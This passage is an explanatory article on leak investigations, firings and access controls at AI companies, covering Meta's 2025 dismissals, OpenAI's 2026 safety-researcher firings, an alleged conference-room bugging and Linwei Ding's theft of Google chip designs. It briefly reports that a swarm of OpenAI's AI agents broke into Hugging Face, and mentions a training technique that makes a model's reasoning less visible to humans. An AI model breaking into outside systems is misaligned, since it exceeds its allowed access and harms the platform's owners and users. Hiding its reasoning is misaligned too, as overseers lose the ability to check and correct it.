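# Leak investigations, firings and restricted access to information at AI companies

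## What counts as a leak at an AI company, and how companies respond

Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, keep much of their work confidential, but employees sometimes share parts of it with outsiders. OpenAI and Meta have tried to identify leakers and have fired employees they accused of leaking. OpenAI has also let fewer employees see certain projects, mainly because it fears espionage. Much of the dispute over these measures is about who receives the information. The same company rule may forbid an employee to give a training method to a foreign intelligence service, which could end the company's lead, and to give a test result to a regulator, which could prevent an accident.

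### What the companies keep confidential

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Whoever copies the weights can run the model and adapt it to new purposes without paying for the research behind it. Weights are stored in files, so a company can keep them on a few guarded servers.

Algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for building or training models, are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, calls them algorithmic insights. Some take tens of thousands of lines of code, while others are short enough for one researcher to explain to another at a party, such as a trick for tuning a model. The same method may exist in code, a design document, a slide for executives and several people's memories. OpenAI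 used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace chat program, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI says it now restricts access to sensitive work and keeps much of it in separate, tightly controlled repositories.

Stolen weights can be used immediately, but they are only one model, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's judgments of a model's answers to steer its training. A rival who had obtained it before publication could have made each of its later models markedly more useful. A method's value depends on the recipient, since someone without computing power, data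 and engineers can do little with a training recipe except sell it. It also depends on how long the advantage lasts, which can be anywhere from weeks to years. For language models tested between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

Companies also guard information that can't be used to run or train a model. This includes plans for what to release and when, safety findings about how a model misbehaves or how well its safeguards hold, and internal disputes that surface in memos, chat messages and staff meetings. At Meta, a recording of an all-hands meeting that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg held in January 2025 reached several news outlets almost immediately, according to *Meta Says It Has Fired 20 Employees For Leaking Information* (Shibu, 2025).

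### Who might receive it

Possible recipients include foreign states, rival companies, reporters, regulators and other public officials, members of the company's own board, and outside evaluators, which are independent organizations that a company lets examine its models or incidents. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, took that role in 2026, when OpenAI asked it to investigate how a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The table shows how each group might typically use each kind of information.

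| Information | Foreign state or rival company | Reporter | Regulator, board member or outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run and adapt the model at once | Little direct use, though a theft would be a story | Test the model directly |
| Algorithmic secrets | Train better models with less computing power | Explain how a company got ahead | Judge whether a method makes a model harder to supervise |
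| Product plans | Time or design a competing product | Announce a product early | Schedule a review before release |
| Safety findings | Learn which safeguards are weak | Tell the public about a danger | Demand a fix or a delay |
| Internal disputes | Find unhappy employees to recruit | Show how the company makes decisions | Check what executives have told them |

One document can fall into several of these cells at once. Suppose a researcher writes an internal memo on a safety flaw in a new model. The memo describes a training method that makes the model better at its tasks, presents test results showing that the method also makes the model's reasoning harder for people to follow, and records that managers intend to release the model anyway. Rivals would want to copy the method, which makes the memo a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because outsiders do not generally know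 it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A regulator would see the test results as evidence of danger, and a reporter would consider the managers' decision newsworthy. Many memos would still give a useful warning with the technical details blacked out, but here the flaw comes from the method itself, so an expert would learn little from a warning that left it out.

On 1 September 2026, the technology news site The Information published an article about security concerns over a secret technique in Astra, an OpenAI model, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The technique reportedly improves the model's performance but makes its reasoning steps less visible to humans, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). OpenAI is said to have treated the article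 as a possible leak of design details, though a reader worried about supervising such models could see the same details as a warning.

### Leaks and protected disclosures

A leak is the disclosure of a company's non-public information to an outsider without the company's permission, whatever the motive. A spy who sells code, an engineer who talks too freely at a conference, and a researcher who sends an alarming test result to a newspaper have all leaked. Meta's policy likewise forbids employees to leak internal information "no matter the intent", in the words of a spokesperson quoted by Roush (2025) in *Facebook parent fires 20 for leaking information*. The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about human channels, including casual conversation, which technical controls alone cannot close.

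In practice, it can be unclear who counts as an outsider and what an employee has permission to share. Board members are hardly outsiders, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2024, has said that HR gave him an official warning for sharing a security memo with the board, according to thezvi's summary of his account in *OpenAI #8*. With outside evaluators, the limits of permission can be unclear because the company wants them to know some things and not others. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and was dismissed in 2026, said the company objected to how he communicated with METR.

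Companies also approve the release of some information. When the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, pressed OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, the company pointed to a conference presentation, a blog post and assessments by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. An official who relies on such material learns only what the company is willing to let outsiders read. That may be a lot, but the official cannot easily tell what is missing, while an employee sometimes can.

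A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids an employer to punish the employee. Legislatures and courts can protect a disclosure that the company has not permitted, so a single act can be both a leak and a protected disclosure. This happens, for example, when an employee sends a safety memo to a regulator without the company's permission and a statute covers that kind of report. Sending the same memo to a reporter may not be protected. In a letter from the Office of Sen. Schatz, US senators asked OpenAI to describe its non-retaliation policies and its whistleblower channels, including to whom those channels report.

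Whistleblower protection also appears in security advice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection for algorithmic secrets, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. The second level includes whistleblower reporting and protection, along with security training and exit procedures for departing staff. One plausible reason for including whistleblower measures is that an employee who trusts an internal channel has less need to look for an external one.

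### Restricting access and finding the source

Companies limit what any one person can give away by compartmentalizing information, so that each employee sees only what their work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a company in which a researcher who selects training data needs to know how the data affects a valuable new training recipe. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. With even informal limits, the head of the recipe's team sends the researcher a summary, and an intruder who takes over the researcher's account finds only that summary. OpenAI reportedly calls its version "information tenting" (The Decoder, *OpenAI is ramping up security*).

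Once information is out, a company may open a leak investigation, an attempt to find out who disclosed it. The usual steps are these:

- A news story or a suspicious object prompts the inquiry; at OpenAI in September 2026 it was the Astra article.
- Investigators match the published details against internal files and messages and list who had access, a task for which OpenAI reportedly uses a special version of ChatGPT that can search employees' Slack and email, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*.
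- They review physical evidence such as camera footage, which placed an OpenAI engineer near a conference room where the company had found a hidden recorder, as described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).
- They interview suspects and may ask to check their devices, as OpenAI's security team reportedly did when it asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.
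- Where a company has prepared for leaks in advance, they look for marked copies, versions of a document altered slightly for each recipient so that a leaked text identifies who received it.
- The company then disciplines or dismisses the person it holds responsible, and may refer a suspected crime to the police; OpenAI dismissed the engineer and reported the recorder to the FBI.

Some of these steps provide much stronger evidence than others. A record that someone opened a document shows that they could have leaked it, but dozens of colleagues may have opened it too. The report about ChatGPT rests on one person's account, and The Decoder notes that it is unclear whether the method has caught anyone. A marked copy is stronger evidence because it ties the text to one recipient, although somebody else may have taken that recipient's copy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reserve such marking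 for the fourth of their five levels, which is meant for defending against the ordinary operations of leading intelligence agencies. Compartmentalization also helps investigators because it limits how many people had access and could be suspects.

### Timeline

- April 2024: OpenAI fires two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking, as The Information learns from a person with knowledge of the matter.
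- February 2025: Meta confirms that it has fired about 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company.
- July 2025: The Financial Times reports stricter information controls and staff vetting at OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).
- 1 October 2026: The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.
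- 9 October 2026: Federal agents arrest Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of planting the recorder.

The changes came before the July 2025 newspaper report. People close to OpenAI, cited in OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, said the company had been strengthening its security since 2024 and moved faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had improperly copied its models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another and doesn't require an employee to leak anything. DeepSeek has not commented on the claims.

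### Where the positions part

Supporters of strict security argue that companies should restrict access and guard against insider threats because foreign states and rivals badly want their technology. An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, discloses or damages what they can reach. Employers argue that staff accept a duty of confidentiality when they join, and that a company may dismiss anyone who breaks it, whatever the motive. Critics argue that broad secrecy rules and abrupt dismissals have a chilling effect, meaning that people hold back even permitted speech because they fear punishment or cannot tell what is allowed.

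People in this dispute do not divide neatly by position. Critics often cite Aschenbrenner's dismissal, yet he wrote his memo to urge better protection of model weights and algorithmic secrets against espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. The dispute is mostly about safety findings, and about algorithmic secrets that bear on safety. Hardly anyone involved defends giving a model's weights to a foreign state.

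The two sides disagree about why the companies fired people. OpenAI said that the 2026 dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", while Balesni believes that the company fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests; ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. The sides also disagree about whether restricted access hinders spies more than it hinders employees who talk to the press, and whether the crackdowns have cost reporters their sources. The three researchers wrote that colleagues were now "afraid to speak", but their account describes the mood inside one company and doesn't establish how many people stopped talking, or to whom. It is also unclear whether a company can write a rule that stops the sale of a training method and still lets an employee warn a regulator that the method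 is dangerous.

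## The security case: spies and thieves among employees

Security specialists worry about employees because employees are already past most of a company's defenses. A hacker abroad has to find a flaw in the company's software, avoid its monitoring and work out which files are worth taking. An engineer with a work account can open many of those files as part of the job and knows which ones matter. A foreign intelligence service can therefore avoid much of the hacking by recruiting an employee or helping its own candidate get hired. Debts, an offer from a competitor or a threat against relatives can also lead someone who joined with no bad intentions to spy or steal years after any background check.

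### Why companies limit the number of people with access

Weights and algorithmic secrets need different defenses. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes. If the company limits data leaving the servers that hold the weights to one megabyte a second, copying them out takes about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Such a limit can't stop an engineer from repeating a one-sentence algorithmic secret in conversation. The surest protection is to keep the engineer from learning it in the first place, which is the main argument for compartmentalization, including OpenAI's information tenting.

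Suppose each employee who knows a secret has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving it away in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of *n* employees gives it away is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 63 percent for 1,000 employees and about 2 percent for 20. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, and the real benefit of restricting access is probably smaller, because a competent spy would target the 20 people who know the secret instead of choosing employees at random. But 20 people are also much easier to vet, train and watch than 1,000.

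Theft of this kind is also hard to undo. A company can sue a thief and a court can jail one, but neither can make a rival forget a training method or retrieve weights copied to a server abroad. Security staff therefore conclude that they have to act before they know anyone's intentions, which means restricting honest employees too. They can fairly say that this accuses nobody, just as a bank may require two people to open its vault without suspecting either.

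### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Nine days earlier, OpenAI staff had found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it around 28 September. People meeting in the room often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

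Much of the case against Alfozan comes from computer records and office cameras. Investigators allege that he used a productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of its leaders (Kanchwala, 2026, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*). In late September, someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife asked how to build a continuous audio recorder. Other requests concerned live listening, recording triggered by speech, and encrypting a memory card so the recordings could be recovered later (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). On 5 October, investigators say, Alfozan went into the conference room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, OpenAI's security staff allegedly found his unattended bag in another room, containing his wallet, his identification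 and a second, similar recorder.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have charged him with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Wall Street Journal. They have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI has said it found no proof that he took source code or customer data. The recorder's contents were encrypted, and it is not known whether it captured any conversation or who would have received one. The charge also covers attempted interception, so prosecutors may not need to prove either point.

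Saudi Arabia came up mainly in the argument over whether Alfozan would flee. He had booked himself, his wife and their baby son one-way tickets to Riyadh via Istanbul, leaving on 12 October. Prosecutors said the Saudi government had originally paid for the wife's and son's tickets, and that a member of the Saudi military booked them another flight after the first fell through. The defense answered that the man was the wife's brother-in-law, and that she had left because of a visa problem and planned to return. Prosecutors also cited Alfozan's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). At a hearing on 19 October, magistrate judge Alex Tse objected to a letter in which the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover the entire bond. Tse said it looked like a "blank check" and ordered Alfozan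 held.

Five weeks later, on 24 November, Tse agreed to release Alfozan. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post. Alfozan must pay half of the $1 million bond, and three longtime friends will guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He must also wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. In its request for his release, the defense wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to assume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). The trial is set for 20 January 2027 before District Judge Vince Chhabria, who has expressed concern that the defense is not getting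 all the evidence it should.

Officials described the arrest in much broader terms than the charge. "For us it is a matter of national security," said Craig Missakian, the US attorney whose office is prosecuting the case. If the allegations are true, an ordinary employee hid a microphone where OpenAI's leaders talked, and the company's security staff would have reason to be alarmed no matter who was meant to listen. But the public evidence about Saudi Arabia concerns Alfozan's contacts, his family's travel and his bail, and nobody has shown that a recording went to anyone there.

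The case only partly supports access limits. Alfozan was not authorized to enter that room, but on the prosecutors' account the rule did not keep him out, and OpenAI depended on employees to find the device, by chance or by searching. A defender of the rule could answer that it forced whoever planted the recorder to do something conspicuous, whereas someone entitled to attend the meetings could simply have listened.

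### Linwei Ding and Google's files

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, ended in a conviction and a sentence, so it is firmer evidence of what an insider can do. Google hired Ding in 2019 to help develop its supercomputing data centers. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The pages covered Google's custom AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, its systems built on graphics processors, a network card that moves data quickly between machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The material showed how to build the systems that train and run large models, and the theft charges did not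 concern any model's weights.

According to the March 2024 indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He also let a colleague scan his badge at a Google building while he was in China, so he appeared to be at work. During the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and then founded one himself. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's designs. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he resigned.

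In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each crime for every category of secret, Courthouse News reported. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors cited his application to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, in which he wrote about helping China reach an international level of computing infrastructure. They also presented evidence that he meant to assist two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

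Chhabria, who also presided over this case, denied Ding a new trial in June but put off deciding the espionage question, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In August he threw out all seven espionage counts for insufficient evidence and left the theft convictions in place, The Standard reported. In the ruling, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

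Chhabria sentenced Ding to 11 months and 29 days in prison. Sentencing guidelines had suggested zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too little for what Ding had done, according to Rosen's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities over the theft. They include Zhisuan, which Ding founded, and MiraclePlus, which invests in Chinese startups, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

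Ding's lawyers told the jury that the documents were not legally trade secrets, and that prosecutors and Google had decided to turn the company's employee rules into criminal law. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) quotes one of them, Lora Krsulich, as saying "You can be a bad employee" and "That is not a crime." In closing, the defense argued that Ding had never intended to use the documents for his startup or for the Chinese government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The jury rejected these arguments, and the theft verdict survived the judge's later review. But the distinction behind them is sound and applies well beyond this case. An employee can break a confidentiality rule without stealing a trade secret, and can steal a trade secret without working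 for a state.

Security staff have reason to worry about how much such a clumsy thief took. Ding kept uploading material for about a year while working at one of the world's largest technology companies, and a trained spy would presumably have been harder to catch. Ding must have needed some of the material for his work, but it is less clear that he needed all seven categories. Compartmentalization would at least have kept him from whatever he did not need. Closer monitoring of employees' uploads might have stopped him sooner without restricting anyone's access to projects.

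### The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's messages

Limits on internal access can also reduce what an outsider finds after breaking in. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but did not reach the systems in which OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff about the breach at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and, they believed, was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

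A company forum lets engineers get answers from people on other teams, but this shared access also means that one stolen login may expose many teams' unpublished ideas. The hacker who breached OpenAI's forum would probably have obtained less information if the company had split it by project. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner sent the board his memo urging better security.

OpenAI had decided not to announce the breach, and the Times learned of it from people familiar with the incident, apparently without the company's permission. This is awkward for advocates of secrecy, because one of the better-known pieces of evidence that OpenAI needed stronger security became public through a leak.

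### RAND's security levels and the companies' promises

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by RAND in May 2024 and written by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, is the most influential attempt to define how much security is enough. It lists 38 ways an attacker might obtain a model's weights, including bribing or coercing staff, and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a company at each level could probably stop.

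| Level | Attackers the company should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organizations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Protection against insiders starts at the third level, so a company could reach the second and still be unable to stop a determined employee. The study recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access and setting up a program to detect insider threats. It judged the fifth level out of reach at the time. The study is more than two years old and deals with weights, so algorithmic secrets needed a separate set of levels, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues provided in 2026.

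Companies took up parts of this scheme in their own policies. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in 2025, matches dangerous capabilities to RAND's levels and recommends stronger protection for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for restricting access to critical systems according to people's jobs and what they need to know. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, but Meta declined. The code commits signatories to protecting against insider threats, with measures that include background checks on people who could access the weights of unreleased models.

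Anthropic was unusually specific about the limits of its security. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to model weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the servers that hold them. But it excluded "sophisticated insiders", including employees with standing access to systems that process weights, from the attackers its security standard was meant to stop. Critics saw this as weakening an earlier promise. The exclusion was also an admission that Anthropic could not vouch for its defenses against the people with the best chance of taking a model.

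These promises are hard for outsiders to check. A company can publish its rule that two people must approve access, but it will not want to publish which systems the rule does not cover or how often staff bypass it. OpenAI's 2026 assurance that it keeps much of its sensitive work in restricted repositories is also hard to check, and it came after employees had complained for years about lax security. An outside evaluator could test such claims without publishing the details. Otherwise, outsiders have to rely on what the company or its employees tell them.

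### Who received the information

The incidents look less alike when sorted by recipient.

| Incident | Was an insider responsible? | What was at stake | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder at OpenAI, 2026 | Prosecutors say so; the engineer denies it | Executives' conversations, if it captured any | Unknown |
| Google files, 2022–2023 | Yes | Chip designs and data-center software | Ding himself, who was founding a possible rival; the judge found too little evidence of intent to benefit the Chinese government |
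| OpenAI messages, 2023 | No known insider | Employees' discussions of new technology | An unidentified hacker, whom executives believed to be a private individual |

None of these incidents was a disclosure to the press, so they support measures against theft but are not evidence that employees who talk to reporters endanger a company's secrets in the same way. No one has proved that a state received anything in any of the three. OpenAI's allegation against DeepSeek involves a rival but no insider.

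Supporters of tight control can reply that three incidents are a poor sample. The public hears about thieves who were caught, and capable intelligence services try hard to avoid detection. Companies may also keep quiet about what they find, as OpenAI did in 2023. The lack of a proven case is therefore little reassurance. But outsiders also can't tell how common such spying is, so a company that cites hidden cases is asking them to take its word.

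When a company gives an engineer access to a file, it cannot know whether the contents will later go to a spy, a competitor, a reporter or a regulator. Security staff conclude that fewer people should have access. But excluding possible thieves also excludes some possible critics, and a researcher shut out of a project can no longer notice that its method is dangerous.

How much security measures hinder safety warnings depends on what the company is protecting. A cap on outgoing traffic that stops someone from copying two terabytes of weights doesn't stop an employee from describing one test result to a regulator. An alarm that goes off when someone uploads hundreds of pages would have caught Ding but would rarely catch a person sending a single memo. Companies can therefore be very strict about weights and bulk copying with little effect on safety warnings. But when a secret fits in a sentence,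 as a training method might, controls strict enough to stop a leak would also block a warning about it, because the warning can be just as short.

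## The employer's case: Meta's 2025 firings and the duty of confidentiality

Employers also argue that an employee who leaks has broken a promise, whatever the motive. Unlike the security case, this argument doesn't depend on there being spies or thieves. New employees at technology companies usually sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company relies on it when it gives them access to meetings, documents and chat channels.

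Employers have a practical reason to disregard leakers' motives, because they can rarely verify them and almost anyone who leaks can claim to have acted for the public good. If good intentions were an excuse, every employee could decide alone which secrets to keep, including ones that colleagues had spent years developing.

Confidentiality also lets a chief executive admit to staff that a product is failing or that a plan may change. Colleagues can share half-formed ideas without worrying that someone will pass them to a reporter. A team that has spent two years on a device can present it finished, before rivals have prepared a response. Pringle (2025), in *Meta said it would fire staff who leaked company intel*, adds that because of competition over AI, executives have a serious problem if they can't trust staff with sensitive information.

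Few people think a promise of confidentiality obliges anyone to hide a danger to others, and US labor law lets many employees discuss their working conditions even if their contracts forbid it. But many leaks expose no danger, and Meta's crackdown in early 2025 was mostly a response to such leaks.

### From the January meeting to the firings

Meta's staff were already unhappy when Mark Zuckerberg addressed them on 30 January 2025. He had recently loosened the company's moderation of online speech, ended its diversity programs and announced layoffs of "low-performers", who made up about 5 percent of the workforce. Meta had also changed the meeting's format because earlier meetings had leaked. Employees used to vote on questions, and Zuckerberg answered the most popular, according to Quartz. Meta dropped the vote and removed the side chat where staff could comment during presentations. Its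 human resources department planned to skip questions whose answers would be unproductive if they leaked, according to *‘There Are Repercussions’* (Shibu, 2025).

The meeting leaked anyway, and 404 Media obtained the audio. In it, Zuckerberg said, "Everything I say leaks. And it sucks, right?" He told employees he wanted to speak openly but would leave out some topics because they were "value-destroying" for him to discuss. He addressed the main themes from a poll instead of taking direct questions. Meta had more than 70,000 employees, and accounts of the meeting quickly reached Business Insider, The New York Times and The Verge, according to The Daily Beast.

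Later that day Guy Rosen, Meta's chief information security officer, warned staff in a memo that the company would fire leakers. He mostly cited the effect on colleagues, writing that after a leak Meta's "teams become demoralized and we all waste time" that would be better spent on products. He also wrote that Meta had recently dismissed employees who had leaked confidential information and "exfiltrated sensitive documents", so the firings had begun before the 20 dismissals that made the news. The memo also leaked, and Heath published parts of it in *Meta warns that it will fire leakers in leaked memo*.

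After the meeting leaked, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, posted a link to a news story about it in an internal group called "Let's Fix Meta". He wrote that he had seen the angry and sad reactions to the new format and shared "a sense of loss about it", but that the story made clear "it was the right call".

In a question-and-answer session in early February, Bosworth complained of "a tremendous number of leaks" and said the company was "making progress on catching people". The Verge reported his remarks in *Meta goes to war with leakers*, based on a recording of the session.

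On 27 February Meta confirmed that it had fired "roughly 20" people for leaking information, after an investigation. The Verge's *Meta is firing about 20 employees for leaking information* broke the news and quoted Dave Arnold, a Meta spokesperson, who said "we expect there will be more". Arnold said Meta tells employees when they join, and reminds them periodically, that its policy forbids leaking "no matter the intent".

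Arnold's statement closely follows the promise argument, that the company did not need to show what harm the employees had done because it had told them the rule and they had broken it. This reasoning makes the rule easy to apply equally, but nothing in the statement suggests that Meta would treat an employee who passed on evidence of a danger differently from one who passed on a launch date.

### What got out

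The leaks reporters described were of meetings, memos and product plans. None of the published accounts involved anyone stealing model weights or passing a training method to another company.

| Leaked material | Contents | What the employer stood to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and accounts of the 30 January meeting | Zuckerberg on leaks, AI and the Trump administration | Candor |
| Rosen's memo | A warning that Meta would fire leakers | Trust among colleagues |
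| Recording of Bosworth's session | The search for leakers, and replies to unhappy staff | Candor |
| Bosworth's memo to Reality Labs, the hardware and metaverse division | Why 2025 would decide the division's reputation | Candor, and some surprise |
| Stories about unannounced products | Plans for future releases | Surprise |

Meta did not disclose who the 20 people were, what they had shared or who had received it, so nobody outside the company can say which of these leaks, if any, they were responsible for. eNCA's *Meta fires employees for leaks amid Zuckerberg's Trump pivot* reported that they had leaked to the media, and the timing makes that likely. But Arnold said only that they had shared information "outside the company", which could include a competitor or a friend. Meta did not publicly report any espionage. Rosen's remark about sensitive documents suggests that some of the people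 dismissed earlier had taken more than gossip, but he did not say what they took or for whom.

Meta didn't explain how it identified the 20 either. In 2017 the company, then called Facebook, investigated an employee who had given the press some innocuous information. A manager told him he was in line for a promotion, then led him into a room where the company's investigators were waiting. They had records of a screenshot he had taken and of links he had clicked or hovered over, according to The Guardian's *'They'll squash you like a bug'* (2018). Meta may have used similar records in 2025, but no public evidence confirms it.

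These leaks did varying amounts of harm, and Meta's case is strongest for product plans. The public usually learns of a product when it goes on sale, so an early story gives readers a few months' notice at most, while the company loses the surprise and rivals gain time to respond. Readers learned more from leaks of what Zuckerberg told staff about layoffs or politics, which might never have become public otherwise. The leak of the January meeting revealed few business secrets. 404 Media noted that Zuckerberg repeated many things he had already said in public, including that AI might replace software engineers and that open-source AI would soon overtake closed systems.

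Rosen's point about morale is harder to assess. People probably dislike finding a private discussion in the news, but The Verge attributed the low morale at Meta to the policy changes and the layoffs, which would have upset many employees even without any leaks. Investigations can also damage trust. After a manager has used a false promotion to bring someone to an interrogation, colleagues who hear of it have reason to doubt good news from their own managers.

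### Bosworth's argument against giving way

Bosworth also told staff that people seemed to think a leak would put pressure on the company to change, when "The opposite is more likely." Meta had "always played the repeat game", he said. In a repeated game, the same players meet repeatedly, so each has to consider what its choice today will teach the others. If executives reverse an unpopular decision after it appears in the press, employees learn that leaking works, and more of them will leak the next time. Executives who refuse to give way may lose one argument in public, but they discourage later leaks.

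The reasoning is partly sound, but the refusal applies even when the leaker is right. Suppose a leaked memo shows that a product is unsafe and executives privately agree. Fixing the product at once would reward the leak, but waiting would leave users exposed in order to discourage employees from leaking. To avoid this choice, a company needs an internal channel through which employees can sometimes win the same change without leaking.

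The same session was a discouraging example of how Meta handled employees' questions internally. An employee asked Bosworth about Zuckerberg's public remarks that companies needed more "masculine energy", but described them inaccurately. Digitpatrox's *Meta CTO says the company is working to ‘catch’ leakers* reports that Bosworth told her in front of the audience that she plainly had not listened to the interview and that this was "not acceptable". The exchange may well have discouraged staff who watched it from asking hard questions themselves, and executives who want to speak candidly to employees need employees to feel able to speak too.

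### Tighter limits after February 2025

Meta went on to recruit for a team called Insider Trust, according to Gazetteer SF's *Meta is assembling a new team to hunt down leakers*. A job listing sought an engineer to improve the company's tools for detecting malicious activity and "carry out complex internal investigations" with the legal and human resources teams. Despite Arnold's prediction, Meta doesn't appear to have announced a second round of firings for leaks in 2025 or 2026. It may have dismissed people quietly, as it had before Rosen's memo.

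Meta tightened access to its AI research. In the summer of 2025 Zuckerberg gathered the company's AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs and put a small research group, known as TBD Lab, next to his desk. Staff needed badges with special privileges and had to pass two layers of security to enter the new lab, according to Huang's *The People With Power at Meta Superintelligence Labs*. The company's internal organization charts named other employees but not the members of TBD Lab, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Reportify's *Mark Zuckerberg's Costly AI Talent Hunt Sparks Backlash As Million-Dollar Recruits Quit*.

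There is little evidence that these limits were the next stage of the campaign against leakers. Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg said he kept the group to about 50 people for the sake of its work, comparing it to a boat on which everyone has to contribute. Hiding names from the charts might also have made it harder for competitors to recruit the researchers, some of whom Meta had hired away from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The lab was not closed to every journalist either, since Alex Heath, who had broken the story of the 20 firings, walked through it while visiting Meta to interview Zuckerberg. *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, published in his newsletter, Sources, describes researchers moving between desks and whiteboards he could not decipher.

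In April 2026 Meta began recording US employees' clicks, keystrokes and browsing to train AI agents on how people work, rather than to find leakers. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the program. Meta suspended it on 22 June, after private conversations and performance data had become accessible to all staff, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed the data. Even so, its failure to protect employees' private information weakens the argument that they owe the company confidentiality as a matter of mutual trust.

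### Whether candor returns

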